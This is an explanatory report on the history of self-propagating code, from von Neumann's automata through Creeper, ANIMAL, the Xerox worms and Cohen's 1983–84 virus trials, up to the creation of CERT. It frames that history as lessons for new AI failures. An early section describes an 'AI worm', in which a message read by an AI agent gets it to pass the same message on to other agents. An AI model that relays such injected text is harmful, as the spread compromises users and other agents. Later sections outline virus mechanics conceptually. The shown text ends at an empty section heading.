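# How long it took to recognize self-propagating code as a threat, and the lessons for new kinds of AI failure

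## What is self-propagating code, and when is a threat recognized?

Self-propagating code is a program that copies itself and spreads the copies to other programs or machines. Computer viruses and worms are the familiar kinds, but the idea is older than either name. In December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on machines that build copies of themselves. The lectures were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In 1971, a program named Creeper moved from computer to computer across the ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew. But the United States had no standing team to deal with such programs until after the Morris worm spread to thousands of machines overnight on 2 November 1988. The Defense Department set one up within weeks.

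One can defend 39 years, 17 years, 4 years or 12 days as the time recognition took, depending on where the count starts. Anyone who wants to compare this case with new kinds of AI failure has to choose a starting point first, because the comparison is useless without one.

### Viruses, worms, Trojan horses and AI agents

A virus is self-propagating code that inserts itself into other programs and runs when they run. One example is Elk Cloner, which a Pittsburgh high school student wrote as a prank. According to Scientific American's *Computer Viruses Are 25 Years Old*, it spread in 1982 among Apple II owners who swapped files on floppy disks, and it showed them a short poem about its ability to spread.

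A worm is self-propagating code that runs on its own and spreads between machines over a network. Many office workers received one in May 2000, in an e-mail from someone they knew with the subject line ILOVEYOU. Opening the attachment sent the same message to everyone in the recipient's address book, according to *Information Security*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

That report classed ILOVEYOU as both a virus and a worm, which follows from two rival definitions. In *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, Reynolds (1989) defined a virus as code that needs a host program to activate it and a worm as code that does not. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) instead defined a worm as code that spreads unaided and a virus as code that needs a person to help it spread, usually unknowingly. ILOVEYOU was a worm by Reynolds's definition because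 it was a separate file, and a virus by GAO's because somebody had to open it. The definitions used here follow Reynolds, but documents from the late 1980s often do not. GAO itself called the Morris worm a virus "in deference to popular use", and "the Internet virus" in papers of that period nearly always means the Morris worm.

A Trojan horse is a program that does what the user expects while secretly doing something harmful. For example, a free game might work normally while it copies the player's passwords. The program does not need to copy itself to spread, because people who like the game pass it along.

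An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. For example, an agent asked to book a train ticket might open the railway's website, compare departures and fill in the form. Nothing in this task is self-propagating, but if a message the agent reads can get it to send the same message to another agent, and so on, the text spreads much as a worm does. An AI worm is self-propagating code or text that relies on an AI model to spread.

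### Why copying changes the risk

Suppose a payroll program has a fault that deletes records. The fault reaches another office only when someone installs the program there, so the harm grows only as fast as people distribute the program.

Self-propagating code spreads copies of itself, and each copy can do the same, so its author does no more work for thousands of copies than for one. The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987) wrote, "Every program that gets infected may also act as a virus". If each copy makes one more copy in each round, a single program becomes 2ⁿ programs after n rounds. That gives 1,024 after ten rounds and 65,536 after sixteen, more than the roughly 60,000 host computers that GAO counted on the Internet in early 1989.

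Real outbreaks follow that curve only at the start, because copies run out of machines they can enter. The Morris worm, for instance, could infect only VAX and Sun-3 computers. But the early growth still takes people by surprise. According to GAO, the first reports of the worm came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and thousands of systems were infected by early the next morning.

Copying also makes a program more likely to do things its author didn't intend. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe leaving a small, well-meant test worm running overnight at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and finding about 100 dead machines in the morning. Copying also makes cleanup harder, because one surviving copy can start the spread again. GAO noted that the same virus could reinfect a personal computer many times, so an attack among PC users might last for months or years.

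How much self-propagating code matters depends on how many machines a copy can reach, and that number grew enormously. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), one of Creeper's two programmers recalled that it could have visited no more than 28 ARPANET sites, the number that ran the operating system it needed. GAO puts the number of Internet hosts at about 200 in 1982, about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 two years later. A program that would have been a curiosity in 1982 would have been a national nuisance by 1989. This is a reason for caution about the longest estimates of the delay in recognizing the threat, because an official who ignored self-copying programs in 1971 had very little to protect from them.

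### Six stages by which to date recognition

In this report, an institution recognizes a threat when it commits money or staff to it or makes rules about it. Talk alone does not count, and neither do some official-looking documents. In June 1989, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, released *Computer Viruses* (Tinto, 1989), a technical report with a notice that it gave its author's views and not the Center's official position. That report would not count as recognition on its own.

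Before recognition there are several earlier points from which one could start a clock. Six stages cover the history:

1. Described: somebody sets out, in a lecture or in print, how the thing could work.
2. Demonstrated: a working example runs, with the consent of the people whose machines it uses.
3. Seen to cause harm: an example does damage or stops machines, even by accident and even inside a laboratory.
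4. Warned about as a threat: somebody states openly that others could use it to do damage.
5. Found in the wild: it spreads among users who did not agree to take part, outside the place where its author wrote it.
6. Acted on by an institution: an organization commits money, staff or rules, which is recognition.

The stages are numbered for convenience, but events did not always happen in that order. Elk Cloner was already circulating in 1982, two years before *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reported tests meant to show how far "viral attack" was a threat. An event can also belong to more than one stage, as the Morris worm does.

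Two of the dates are imprecise. The evidence places Creeper only at some point in 1971 (Kopriva, 2021, *50 years of malware?*). Shoch and Hupp gave no date for the overnight accident at Xerox. Their article appeared in March 1982, but they had prepared an earlier version for a workshop in December 1980, so the accident may have happened a year or more before the date usually given.

The evidence for the last stage is stronger. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that on 14 November 1988 Craig Fields, deputy director for research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The two agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December.

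| Date | Event | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1949 | Von Neumann lectures on self-reproducing machines | Described | von Neumann |
| 1971 | Creeper moves around the ARPANET with operators' consent | Demonstrated | Kopriva |
| By March 1982 | Xerox test worm leaves about 100 machines dead | Seen to cause harm | Shoch and Hupp |
| 1982 | Elk Cloner spreads on Apple II disks | Found in the wild | Scientific American |
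| November 1983 | Cohen conceives a virus as a seminar experiment | Demonstrated | Cohen |
| 1984 | Cohen describes viral attack as a threat | Warned about as a threat | Cohen |
| 1986 | Brain virus spreads on IBM PC disks | Found in the wild | GAO |
| 1987 | Lehigh virus wipes disks at a US university | Seen to cause harm | GAO |
| 1987 | Christmas Tree mails itself across an international network | Found in the wild; seen to cause harm | GAO |
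| 2 November 1988 | Morris worm spreads across the Internet | Found in the wild; seen to cause harm | GAO |
| 14 November 1988 | DARPA and Carnegie Mellon agree to create CERT | Acted on by an institution | Claims Journal |
| 6 December 1988 | DARPA announces CERT | Acted on by an institution | Claims Journal |
| February 1989 | Energy Department begins its own response center | Acted on by an institution | GAO |

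### How long was the delay?

The recognition delay is the time between a stated starting point and the date of recognition. The date of recognition is easier to choose than the starting point. The agreement and the announcement of CERT were 22 days apart, a difference too small to matter when the delay is counted in years. The calculations below use 14 November 1988 as the date of recognition.

CERT meets the test of money and staff, although it was modest. It began with DARPA funding, a coordination center of five people and more than 100 specialists on call, and GAO observed that it could make recommendations but had no authority. It was still a new kind of response, since an informal network of Internet users had dealt with the worm itself, as the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* notes. DARPA made the reason for CERT clear in its press release, DARPA (1988), which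 gave the "recent self-replicating computer program" that had invaded defense and research computers as an example of the threats CERT would handle. If recognition also required rules, its date would be later, because in June 1989 GAO still found no federal law aimed specifically at viruses.

The starting date is where the large differences come from.

| Clock starts at | Delay to 14 November 1988 |
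|---|---|
| Von Neumann's lectures, December 1949 | about 38 years 11 months |
| Creeper, some time in 1971 | between 16 years 10 months and 17 years 10 months |
| Xerox worm article, March 1982 | about 6 years 8 months |
| Cohen's experiment conceived, 3 November 1983 | 5 years 11 days |
| Cohen's warning, some time in 1984 | between 3 years 10 months and 4 years 10 months |
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | 12 days |

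In whole years, CERT (1988) came 39 years after the lectures (1949), 17 years after Creeper (1971) and 4 years after Cohen's warning (1984). The 39-year figure measures how long the idea existed before an institution organized against it. The 4-year figure counts only the time an institution took after a researcher had tested the danger and warned of it in writing. About nine-tenths of the 39 years had passed before Cohen's warning.

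Popular histories add to the confusion by disagreeing about which program was the first virus. Many accounts name Creeper, *Scientific American* names Elk Cloner, and Claims Journal names the Morris worm. A reader who relied only on Claims Journal would conclude that the American response took only 12 days.

The 39-year figure is the weakest of the set. Von Neumann's lectures presented a general theory of automata, covering both the human nervous system and computers, and contained no threat for an official to recognize. The starting date is also debatable. Von Neumann had read a first paper on the theory in September 1948, and few people outside the lecture room could have studied the Illinois lectures before the book appeared in 1966. Counting from the book cuts the delay to 22 years. The 17-year figure has a smaller problem. The original Creeper removed itself from each machine as it left,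 so only one copy existed at a time. Tomlinson's modified version did multiply, but Kopriva could not say how much later it came. The 17 years therefore run from the first program known to have moved itself around a network, and the delay from the first one that multiplied there is somewhat shorter.

The following sections use the 39-year figure only to show how far theory was ahead of practice. They use the 17-year figure for comparisons with AI systems, which are also timed from a first working demonstration. The 4-year figure is the fair one for judging how institutions treated people who warned them, and the 12-day figure is the fair one for judging how fast they acted once a crisis had arrived. Protection is measured separately, starting on 14 November 1988, because the agreement in Pittsburgh did not repair any computers.

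## What had been shown about self-copying programs by 1982?

By March 1982, when Shoch and Hupp's article on the Xerox worms appeared, programmers had been writing self-copying programs for about twenty years, and the theory was older. Most of them were trying to develop a theory of life, make a game, distribute software more easily, or use computers that stood idle at night. A few thought about what might go wrong, but outside fiction hardly anyone wrote about what an enemy might do with such programs.

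### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Von Neumann hoped self-reproduction would lead to machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century. Copying alone did not interest him much. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that he called it trivial in the Illinois lectures because even crystals do it. He wanted machines that could pass changes on to their descendants, so that later generations could do more than earlier ones.

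The obvious design for a self-copying machine, in which it works from a blueprint it carries, leads to an infinite regress. To build a complete copy, the machine needs a blueprint of the whole machine, including the blueprint. That blueprint must then contain a picture of itself, which must contain another picture, and so on.

Von Neumann's design has four parts:

1. A constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
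2. A copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on anything in it.
3. A controller, C, switches A and B on in turn and attaches the new description to the new machine.
4. A description tells the constructor what to build. For a machine X, the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* writes it as f(X).

Give A + B + C the description of a clock, and it produces a clock with a description of a clock attached. Nothing has reproduced yet, because a clock cannot build anything. But the constructor can build whatever a description specifies, so X can also be the machine A + B + C itself. The controller then has the copier duplicate f(A + B + C), has the constructor build a second A + B + C, and ties the two together:

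(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C)

The parent is still there, so there are now two complete machines, and each can repeat the process.

There is no regress because f(A + B + C) describes only the three working parts and not itself. The new machine gets its description from the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The machine therefore uses the description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Either use can come first, since neither alters the description. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the copying first, while Arthur Burks, the colleague who completed von Neumann's book, puts the building first in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969).

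If the description covers a further device in addition to A + B + C, every descendant will also carry that device, whatever it does. Descendants also inherit any chance change to the part of the description that covers the device, which gave von Neumann the evolution he wanted. Sipper points out in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* that biologists found in the following decade that living cells use their genetic material in the same two ways.

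None of this was a program that anybody could run. Von Neumann first pictured his machine afloat on a lake with an endless supply of switches, girders, cutters and welders, which it would recognize, pick up and join. Burks thought the mechanics of the lake added complexity but little insight. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann moved the machine to an infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its own state and those of its four neighbours. He presented that version at Princeton in March 1953. Estimates of the machine's size range from 50,000 to 200,000 squares, Sipper reports, and even a 1995 computer simulation did not show it reproducing, because the machine's description was too long to simulate.

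The idea itself was not obscure. Popular science magazines were writing about it by the mid-1950s, a decade before von Neumann's book came out.

### The recursion theorem and a program that prints itself

A program did not need von Neumann's elaborate constructor to copy itself. Sipper relates that in the late 1960s a researcher named Smith gave a two-page proof, compared with von Neumann's book-length one, that any system capable of general computation can also support self-reproduction.

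The underlying result is the second recursion theorem of the American logician Stephen Kleene, which dates from 1938. In plain words, for anything a computer can do with the text of a program, there is a program that does it with its own text. More exactly, let g(x, y) be any computable procedure that takes a program text x and some other input y. Then there is a program e such that, for every y,

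e(y) = g(e, y)

If g prints x, then e prints itself, and if g writes x into another directory, then e copies itself there. *From Turing machines to computer viruses* (2012), an article in a Royal Society journal, treats the theorem as essential to understanding self-replication.

The proof uses one text in two ways, as von Neumann's design does. For any program x that takes two inputs, let s(x) be x with its own text filled in as the first input, so that it needs only the second input. Let d be the program that takes x and y and computes g(s(x), y), and let e be s(d). Running e on y means running d on its own text and y, so the text of d serves as both the program and part of its data. The result is g(s(d), y), which is g(e, y) because e is s(d).

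A self-printing program makes this concrete. The following two lines of Python, a common programming language, print exactly themselves and do nothing else:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`. The second line prints that text, replacing the placeholder `%r` with a quoted copy of the same text. In the output, `\n` becomes a line break and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The stored text therefore appears twice in the output, once in quotation marks as data and once outside them as the instructions that surround the data. The stored text is the description in von Neumann's scheme, and the second line acts as both the constructor and the copier.

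Programmers were sharing self-copying programs as puzzles by the early 1970s. In *Self-Reproducing Programs*, published in a column called "Computer Recreations", Bratley and Millo (1972) required that the copy be exact and that the program not read any data file, so it could not simply look up its own text. They printed examples in four languages and ran three of them on a computer at the University of Montreal. They remarked that the problem "excites keen programmers" and that their colleagues were now trying it in practically every language on the machine. They did not discuss danger, and their programs posed none, because the copies were put on punched cards, paper or tape and did nothing until somebody loaded them.

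Programs that travel do not need this trick. An ordinary operating system keeps each program as a file, so a program with permission to read and write files can copy its own. Bratley and Millo joked that most computers already had a language in which every program reproduced itself, namely the standard copying utility. The hard part for a travelling program is finding somewhere to put the copy and getting it to run.

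### From the Princeton experiments to ANIMAL

Numbers that copied themselves were running on a real computer in 1953, eighteen years before Creeper. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist interested in evolution, worked night shifts on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton when it was free of defense work. *From Idea to Reality* describes his world as a strip of squares, some of which held whole numbers. In the simplest version, which he first worked out by hand on graph paper, a number n copied itself n squares to the right, or to the left if it was negative. When two numbers tried to copy themselves into the same square, a different number went there instead, as a mutation. On the computer, he used rules under which numbers could reproduce only with the help of others. Groups of numbers that reproduced together emerged, along with parasites.

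Barricelli's numbers are a doubtful starting point for a history of self-propagating code, because they were not programs but data that one program moved around, and they could not leave the strip of memory that held them.

Darwin, a game from August 1961, used real programs that could copy themselves. Victor Vyssotsky, Robert Morris and Douglas McIlroy wrote it at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, for an IBM 7090 mainframe. Each player wrote a small program, and an umpire program loaded two or more of these into the same area of memory. A player's program could probe other locations, kill an opponent it found there and copy itself into free memory. If it probed one of an opponent's protected locations, control passed to the opponent. The last program with surviving copies won.

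A program needed only about 30 instructions to reproduce, find enemy programs and kill them. Morris ended the game after a few weeks with a 44-instruction program that nobody could beat. It recorded where its successful attacks had landed and passed that information on to its copies. In *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003), McIlroy said that a change to the rules would have revived the game, "but we had other things to do".

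The players had a small security problem. Their programs ran directly on the computer, and nothing physically prevented one of them from breaking the rules. The players dealt with this socially, by letting everyone read everyone else's code after each game. This works among colleagues who know each other and share one machine. Morris later went to work for the National Security Agency, and his son wrote the worm of November 1988.

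Creeper was the first of these programs to leave its machine. Bob Thomas wrote it at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm that worked on the ARPANET, to show that a running program could move between computers. According to Shoch and Hupp, who pieced together its history with help from ARPANET veterans, Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, Tenex, and open a connection. It then transferred itself there with its files and current state and kept running. Along the way, it displayed a message inviting people to catch it.

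Ray Tomlinson's later version of Creeper sometimes left copies behind, which then had to be removed. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Reaper was probably the first program written solely to remove another self-propagating program, and it travelled the same way Creeper did.

Neither man seems to have seen Creeper as a threat. It ran with the operators' consent and, as Tomlinson recalled in the OSnews interview, had no unintended effects. BBN's work on it also had a practical use. According to Shoch and Hupp, programmers gave the same ability to move to an air traffic simulation that ran across several ARPANET computers. The simulator for a whole region of airspace could shift from one machine to another while its simulated planes waited.

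Of the early programs, ANIMAL is the most important for dating when the threat was recognized, because it spread to users without their permission. John Walker, a programmer at a large American engineering company with a UNIVAC mainframe, wrote it in April 1974 as a version of a popular game in which the computer tries to guess what animal the player is thinking of. Other UNIVAC users wanted copies, and he had to write a magnetic tape and post it for each request. Walker says in *The Animal Episode* that he got tired of this and in January 1975 wrote PERVADE, a routine that would make a program distribute itself.

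While the player answered questions, PERVADE started a separate process that searched every directory the player could access. If a directory had no copy of ANIMAL, or an older one, PERVADE checked carefully that it would not overwrite anything else, then copied in the current version. Several users shared some of these directories, so the next person to play would spread the game to directories the first player could not access. Eventually someone with special privileges played it, and ANIMAL was copied into the system library, where everyone could find it.

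About a week after its release in San Francisco, ANIMAL was on a company machine near Washington. Some engineers there ran their programs by typing the name of a directory, which made the computer run the program most recently added to it. Engineers who expected a thermal design program instead got ANIMAL, which asked them to think of an animal. Within about a month, tapes exchanged between sites had carried ANIMAL to UNIVAC computers at many locations. Several people told Walker that it had also come on official tapes from UNIVAC, though he never confirmed this.

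PERVADE exploited no bug and broke no security rule. It copied itself only to places where the person playing the game had the right to put it, so access controls did not block it. Walker told Lemos that this was "a threat that all the defenses couldn't do anything about".

He also says he saw the danger at the time and often raised it with programmers and site managers. The managers reacted with what he calls "benign amusement", and the question of what a less friendly author might have done was "lost on almost all" of them. A colleague proposed a second program that would replace every copy of ANIMAL and then delete itself on a set date. Walker objected that one copy on an old archive tape would be enough to restart the spread. The second program proved unnecessary, because in 1976 a new version of the operating system changed the tables that PERVADE read, and PERVADE could no longer find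 anywhere to copy itself. UNIVAC had designed the change before ANIMAL existed. Almost thirty years later, an administrator told Walker that a copy was still running and looking for the old tables.

This account comes mostly from Walker himself, in a 1985 letter and 1996 notes, and people tend to remember themselves as having been right. But he sent *Scientific American* the program's source code and an account from the time with the letter, and he said dozens of people could confirm the episode. If Walker is right about the spread, self-propagating code was in the wild by 1975, seven years before Elk Cloner and nearly 14 years before the agreement to create CERT. Lemos calls PERVADE the first virus on a general-purpose computer system, though it distributed a whole game and did not insert itself into other programs.

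### Risak and Kraus

Two German-language works came closer to the later idea of a virus. In 1972, Veith Risak published an article whose title translates as "Self-reproducing automata with minimal information transfer". It built directly on von Neumann's work and included a working virus written in the low-level language of a Siemens 4004/35 computer. The article presented the virus as an exercise in automata theory, eleven years before Cohen's seminar experiment.

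Jürgen Kraus wrote his diploma thesis on self-reproduction in programs at the University of Dortmund in February 1980. He argued that programs can behave much like biological viruses, four years before Cohen's paper gave the word "virus" its technical meaning.

If Kraus's 1980 thesis warned of misuse, the delay would be longer than the four years counted from Cohen's warning. The thesis's bibliography suggests that it did not, since it lists works on the theory of computation, programming languages, the origin of life and school biology, along with Siemens manuals, but nothing on computer security. Kraus may still have mentioned misuse in passing, but security does not appear to be the subject of the thesis, and there is no good reason to count the delay from 1980.

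Few people probably read the thesis, since it was a student's work in German and no English translation appeared until 2009. THC (2011), a hacker group's blog, called its existence "a little known fact" even among people who studied malicious software. That remark came 31 years after the thesis, so it is poor evidence of who read it in 1980, but it fits Schmundt's judgment in *Der Virus und das Virus* (2004) that the virus-like programs that existed before Cohen's paper had set off no wider debate. Researchers also had no shared word for these programs. Schmundt lists worm, rabbit, elk, creeper, reaper and vampire among the names in use.

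### Harm in fiction

Science fiction had already used the word "virus" for a self-copying program. In Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man", published in *Venture Science Fiction* in May 1970, a program named VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until another computer answers. It then copies itself into that computer, which starts dialling too. The only cure is a second program, VACCINE. Benford described exponential spread between computers without their owners' consent a year before Creeper first moved between computers, which it did with the operators' permission.

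David Gerrold used a similar program in *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), although the novel is mainly about an artificial mind and the virus plays a minor part. John Brunner made the idea central to *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a rebel releases a "tapeworm" into the data network of an oppressive state. An official demands that someone stop it and is told that it can't be killed without "demolishing the net", because it rebuilds any part it loses.

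These writers described harmful spread years before Cohen tested it, but their stories were not usable warnings. A story can assume that the program works, and none of the three gave a security officer anything to check on a real machine. Some engineers read them, though. The Xerox researchers took the word "worm" from Brunner's tapeworm after a colleague, S. Weyer, pointed out the resemblance to their own experiments. They opened their article with a passage from the novel and recommended two more novels to readers who liked both science fiction and programs that span many machines.

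### The accident at Xerox

Shoch and Hupp designed their worm to use idle computers. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Altos, early personal computers, on one local network. Cox (2008) explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that an Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time, so people tended to close theirs before going home. At night, most of the machines ran only a memory test. Shoch and Hupp saw them as a single computer with 100 processors and no program.

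A worm in their sense was one computation spread over several machines, and they called the part on each machine a segment. It grew in five steps:

1. A segment sent a query to another machine to find out whether it was idle.
2. If the machine was running only the memory test, it replied that it was.
3. The segment requested that the machine restart over the network, with the segment itself as the source of the new program.
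4. The machine asked for that program by the normal start-up procedure.
5. The segment sent over a copy of the program it was running.

The segments then exchanged status messages at intervals. If one stopped sending them, the others treated it as failed, and one of them searched for a replacement. Shoch and Hupp used the scheme to show a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, to telephone people at a time they had set, to draw animations, and to test network connections on as many as 120 machines at once.

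The researchers took safety precautions. A worm could not take over an Alto that someone was using, because the machine had to accept the request to restart. Many people left their disks in the drives overnight, and the researchers thought that writing to a colleague's disk would be "a profoundly antisocial act", so they built every worm without the software needed to write to a disk.

The accident happened early in the experiments. One evening the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, with no task except to keep itself running. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the machine looked idle again and the worm soon loaded a new segment onto it. That segment crashed at once, which left the worm still short of a segment, so it tried the next machine and crashed that too.

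Shoch and Hupp never established the cause, but they guessed that one copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its opening instructions no longer worked. Every copy made from it would have had the same fault. The worm would then have stayed incomplete and kept searching for machines, crashing another one each time.

The researchers could not easily find the segments that were still alive. The building was large, nothing on the outside of an Alto showed whether it held a segment, and some of the machines were behind locked doors that morning. But they had built an emergency stop into the worm because of "an ill-formed but very real concern" about something like this. They used a separate program to send every segment a stop command in a special packet over the network, and all worm activity ceased.

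People still had to walk to about 100 crashed Altos and restart them, because a crashed Alto was running no program that could receive a message over the network. The accident did no further harm, which makes it a near miss.

*Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) already mentions the finished animation system in an abstract dated May 1980 and revised that September. The accident must have happened before then, at least eight years before the decision to create CERT.

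Shoch and Hupp identified two ordinary faults that could make a worm grow too large. In the first, machine A can reach machine B but B cannot reach A, so one segment registers the worm as complete while the other searches for a replacement for a partner that is still running. In the second, somebody briefly disconnects the middle of the network. Each half of a two-segment worm then treats the other as dead and starts a new partner on another machine. When the connection comes back, two worms are running on four machines.

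In response to this diagnosis, they made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly received no messages from the others would treat itself as faulty and shut down. A separate "worm watcher" monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew its limit. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them. One ran for more than a month.

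Shoch and Hupp's article draws no lesson about attack. Nearly every safeguard in it depended on a well-meaning programmer. The stop packet worked because the worm contained code to shut down when it received one, and the disks were safe because the researchers had chosen to leave out the disk software. Shoch and Hupp noted that users had to trust the judgment of whoever wrote the programs that might enter their machines, but they did not ask what would happen if that trust was misplaced. They knew of the hostile version from Brunner's novel, which they called a disturbing idea and "quite beyond our current capabilities" in their introduction.

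## What did Fred Cohen prove and demonstrate in 1983 and 1984?

Shoch and Hupp had treated hostile self-copying programs as a subject for novelists. In November 1983, twenty months after their article appeared, Fred Cohen, a graduate student in electrical engineering at the University of Southern California (USC), wrote a program that could take over a shared computer and timed how long it took. Over the next year he showed that such a program could also spread to higher security levels on a computer that enforced military secrecy rules. He also proved that no detector can recognize every virus without ever making a mistake.

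### The seminar and the name

The idea came to Cohen in a computer security class taught by Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption. According to Zandi (2014), in *Computer Virus*, Adleman was talking about a malicious program that someone had put on a time-sharing computer (one that many people use at once) at UCLA. Cohen realized that a program that put copies of itself in other programs would spread like a disease. He dated the idea to 3 November 1983.

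Adleman told ESET, a security company, that Cohen proposed to offer people a program presented as useful, such as one for organizing their files, that would also give Cohen control of their data and privileges. Adleman saw no need to test the idea and answered that it would "obviously work". Cohen kept insisting, so Adleman asked permission from the chairman of the computer science department, who said, "Sure, why not?"

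Both men credit Adleman with the name "virus", but they remember the timing differently. In his 1984 text, Cohen connected the name with the seminar. Adleman recalled that he began using it at some point in their later discussions, when he was also doing research on HIV in a molecular biology laboratory. Others, including Benford in his 1970 story, had already used the word for programs.

Cohen called his program "the first virus", but Elk Cloner was already spreading on Apple II disks. Adleman says neither of them knew of any earlier experiments at the time. Cohen had learned of some by 1987, when he published a version of his paper that cites the Xerox worm.

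### Cohen's definition of a virus

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". The copy does not have to be exact, and the virus does not have to do harm. One of his example viruses would ask the user's permission and then compress program files to save disk space. The definition excludes worms because they do not infect other programs.

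He illustrated the definition with a simple virus, V, which attaches itself to the front of a program. When someone runs that program, V goes first:

1. It picks a program file at random. If the file begins with the marker 1234567, it already contains V, so V picks another.
2. It attaches a copy of itself to the front of the file.
3. It checks whether some condition is true and does damage if it is.
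4. It runs the program the user asked for.

The user sees what they expected, apart from a slight delay. If the condition is a date and the damage is an endless loop, V could spread unnoticed for months, and every infected program would stop working on that date.

### Five trials on a shared computer

Cohen wrote his first working virus, which was about 200 lines long, in eight hours. He wrote it on a busy VAX 11/750, a time-sharing computer running Unix. According to Adleman, the department's faculty, students and administrators all used the same machine.

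Cohen hid the virus in vd, a new program that drew a picture of how a user's files were organized, and announced vd on the system's bulletin board. Because vd was new, users didn't know how fast it should run and couldn't notice that it was slow.

On such a computer, a program has the rights of whoever runs it. When a student ran vd, the virus could change any program the student was allowed to change. If an administrator later ran one of the changed programs, the virus gained the administrator's rights too. On Unix, the root account has every right on the system, so the attack succeeded once the virus gained root's rights.

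Within a week of the seminar, Cohen had received permission to experiment and run five trials. In each one he gained all rights on the system in under an hour. The fastest took less than five minutes, and the average was less than 30 minutes. Each infection took under half a second, and even people who knew about the attack were infected. Cohen had expected to succeed, but he found the speed "quite surprising".

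Cohen designed the virus to do no damage and to leave traces so that it could not spread unnoticed, and he encrypted its parts so that nobody else could use them. He also carried out every infection by hand and cleaned the files afterwards. The trials therefore measured how soon users with privileged access would run a program that somebody else had tampered with, which on this computer happened within minutes. They did not show what a virus would do if left to itself.

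Cohen was careful not to exploit any bugs. If he had, the administrators could have fixed them and considered the matter closed. His virus spread because the computer worked as its designers intended, letting people share programs and giving each program the rights of its user. ANIMAL had spread between UNIVAC computers in 1975 for the same reason. Tinto wrote in 1989 that viruses exploit "the legitimate capabilities of authorized users".

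The attack did not depend on Unix or on Cohen's skill. He and his helpers developed prototypes for three other operating systems, and these could find programs, infect them and cross from one user to another. An experienced Tops-20 user took six hours to develop one, a novice took 20 hours on VMS, and another novice, helped by an experienced programmer, took 30 hours on VM/370. Later viruses were even simpler, and one took 15 minutes and seven lines of the Unix command language. Cohen never got permission to test these on systems in normal use, so the figures show how easy the viruses were to write but not how fast they would have spread.

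### Why military secrecy rules let a virus climb

An official could have replied that a university computer was an easy target and that military systems were stricter. Many of those stricter systems followed a model from MITRE, a government-funded research corporation. Bell and LaPadula (1973) described the model in *Secure Computer Systems* as a basis for studying computer security rigorously. It became the starting point for numerous prototype military systems, according to McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*.

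The Bell-LaPadula model gives every user and every file a security level, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Cohen (1990), in *Models of OS Protection*, sums it up in two rules:

- **No read up:** users cannot read anything above their own level.
- **No write down:** users cannot write anything to a level below their own.

Together, the rules keep secrets from flowing down to people without clearance, but they do not stop anything from flowing up. Suppose Ann has no clearance, Ben is cleared for Secret, and Cora is cleared for Top Secret. Ann writes a report-formatting program and hides a virus in it.

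1. Ben runs Ann's program. The rules permit this, because he is reading from a lower level.
2. The program now has Ben's rights, so the virus copies itself into his Secret programs. The rules permit this too, because it is writing at Ben's own level.
3. Cora runs one of Ben's programs, and the virus enters her Top Secret programs in the same way.

Nobody has broken a rule, and no secret has leaked. If Cora had written the virus, the ban on writing to lower levels would have kept it from reaching Ben and Ann. The user with the lowest clearance can therefore infect the most people. Cohen concluded that, under these rules, programmers whose programs everyone can run must work at the lowest security level, even though they are the ones who most need to be trustworthy.

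Cohen tested this on a Univac 1108 mainframe that enforced the model. The machine's managers agreed in principle within hours in March 1984, but settling the arrangements took until July. Cohen had two weeks and had never used an 1108, and the programmer helping him had not used one in five years. The virus made its first infection after 18 hours of computer time.

After 26 hours of work, Cohen demonstrated the virus to about ten people, including administrators, programmers and security officers. It spread from one user to another and from a lower security level to a higher one. The program was crude, with about 255 lines of code, and took about 20 seconds per infection. Every programmer present thought they could have written a better one in the same time. Cohen ran the test on a dedicated computer with accounts created for it, so it gave no evidence of how fast a virus would spread among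 real users.

Cohen had shown that the Bell-LaPadula model did not keep harmful changes out, but it was designed only to keep secrets in. A model by Kenneth Biba, also of MITRE, reversed the two rules to prevent such changes. It ranks users and files by how much they can be trusted, and forbids reading from a less trusted level or writing to a more trusted one. Under Biba's rules, Ben could not run Ann's program.

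But combining the two models stops people at different levels from exchanging anything if the same people are at the top of both rankings. The secrecy rules keep anything from flowing down, and Biba's rules keep anything from flowing up. Cohen pointed out that each level would then need its own text editor, because nobody could use one written at another level.

### How sharing carries an infection to everyone within reach

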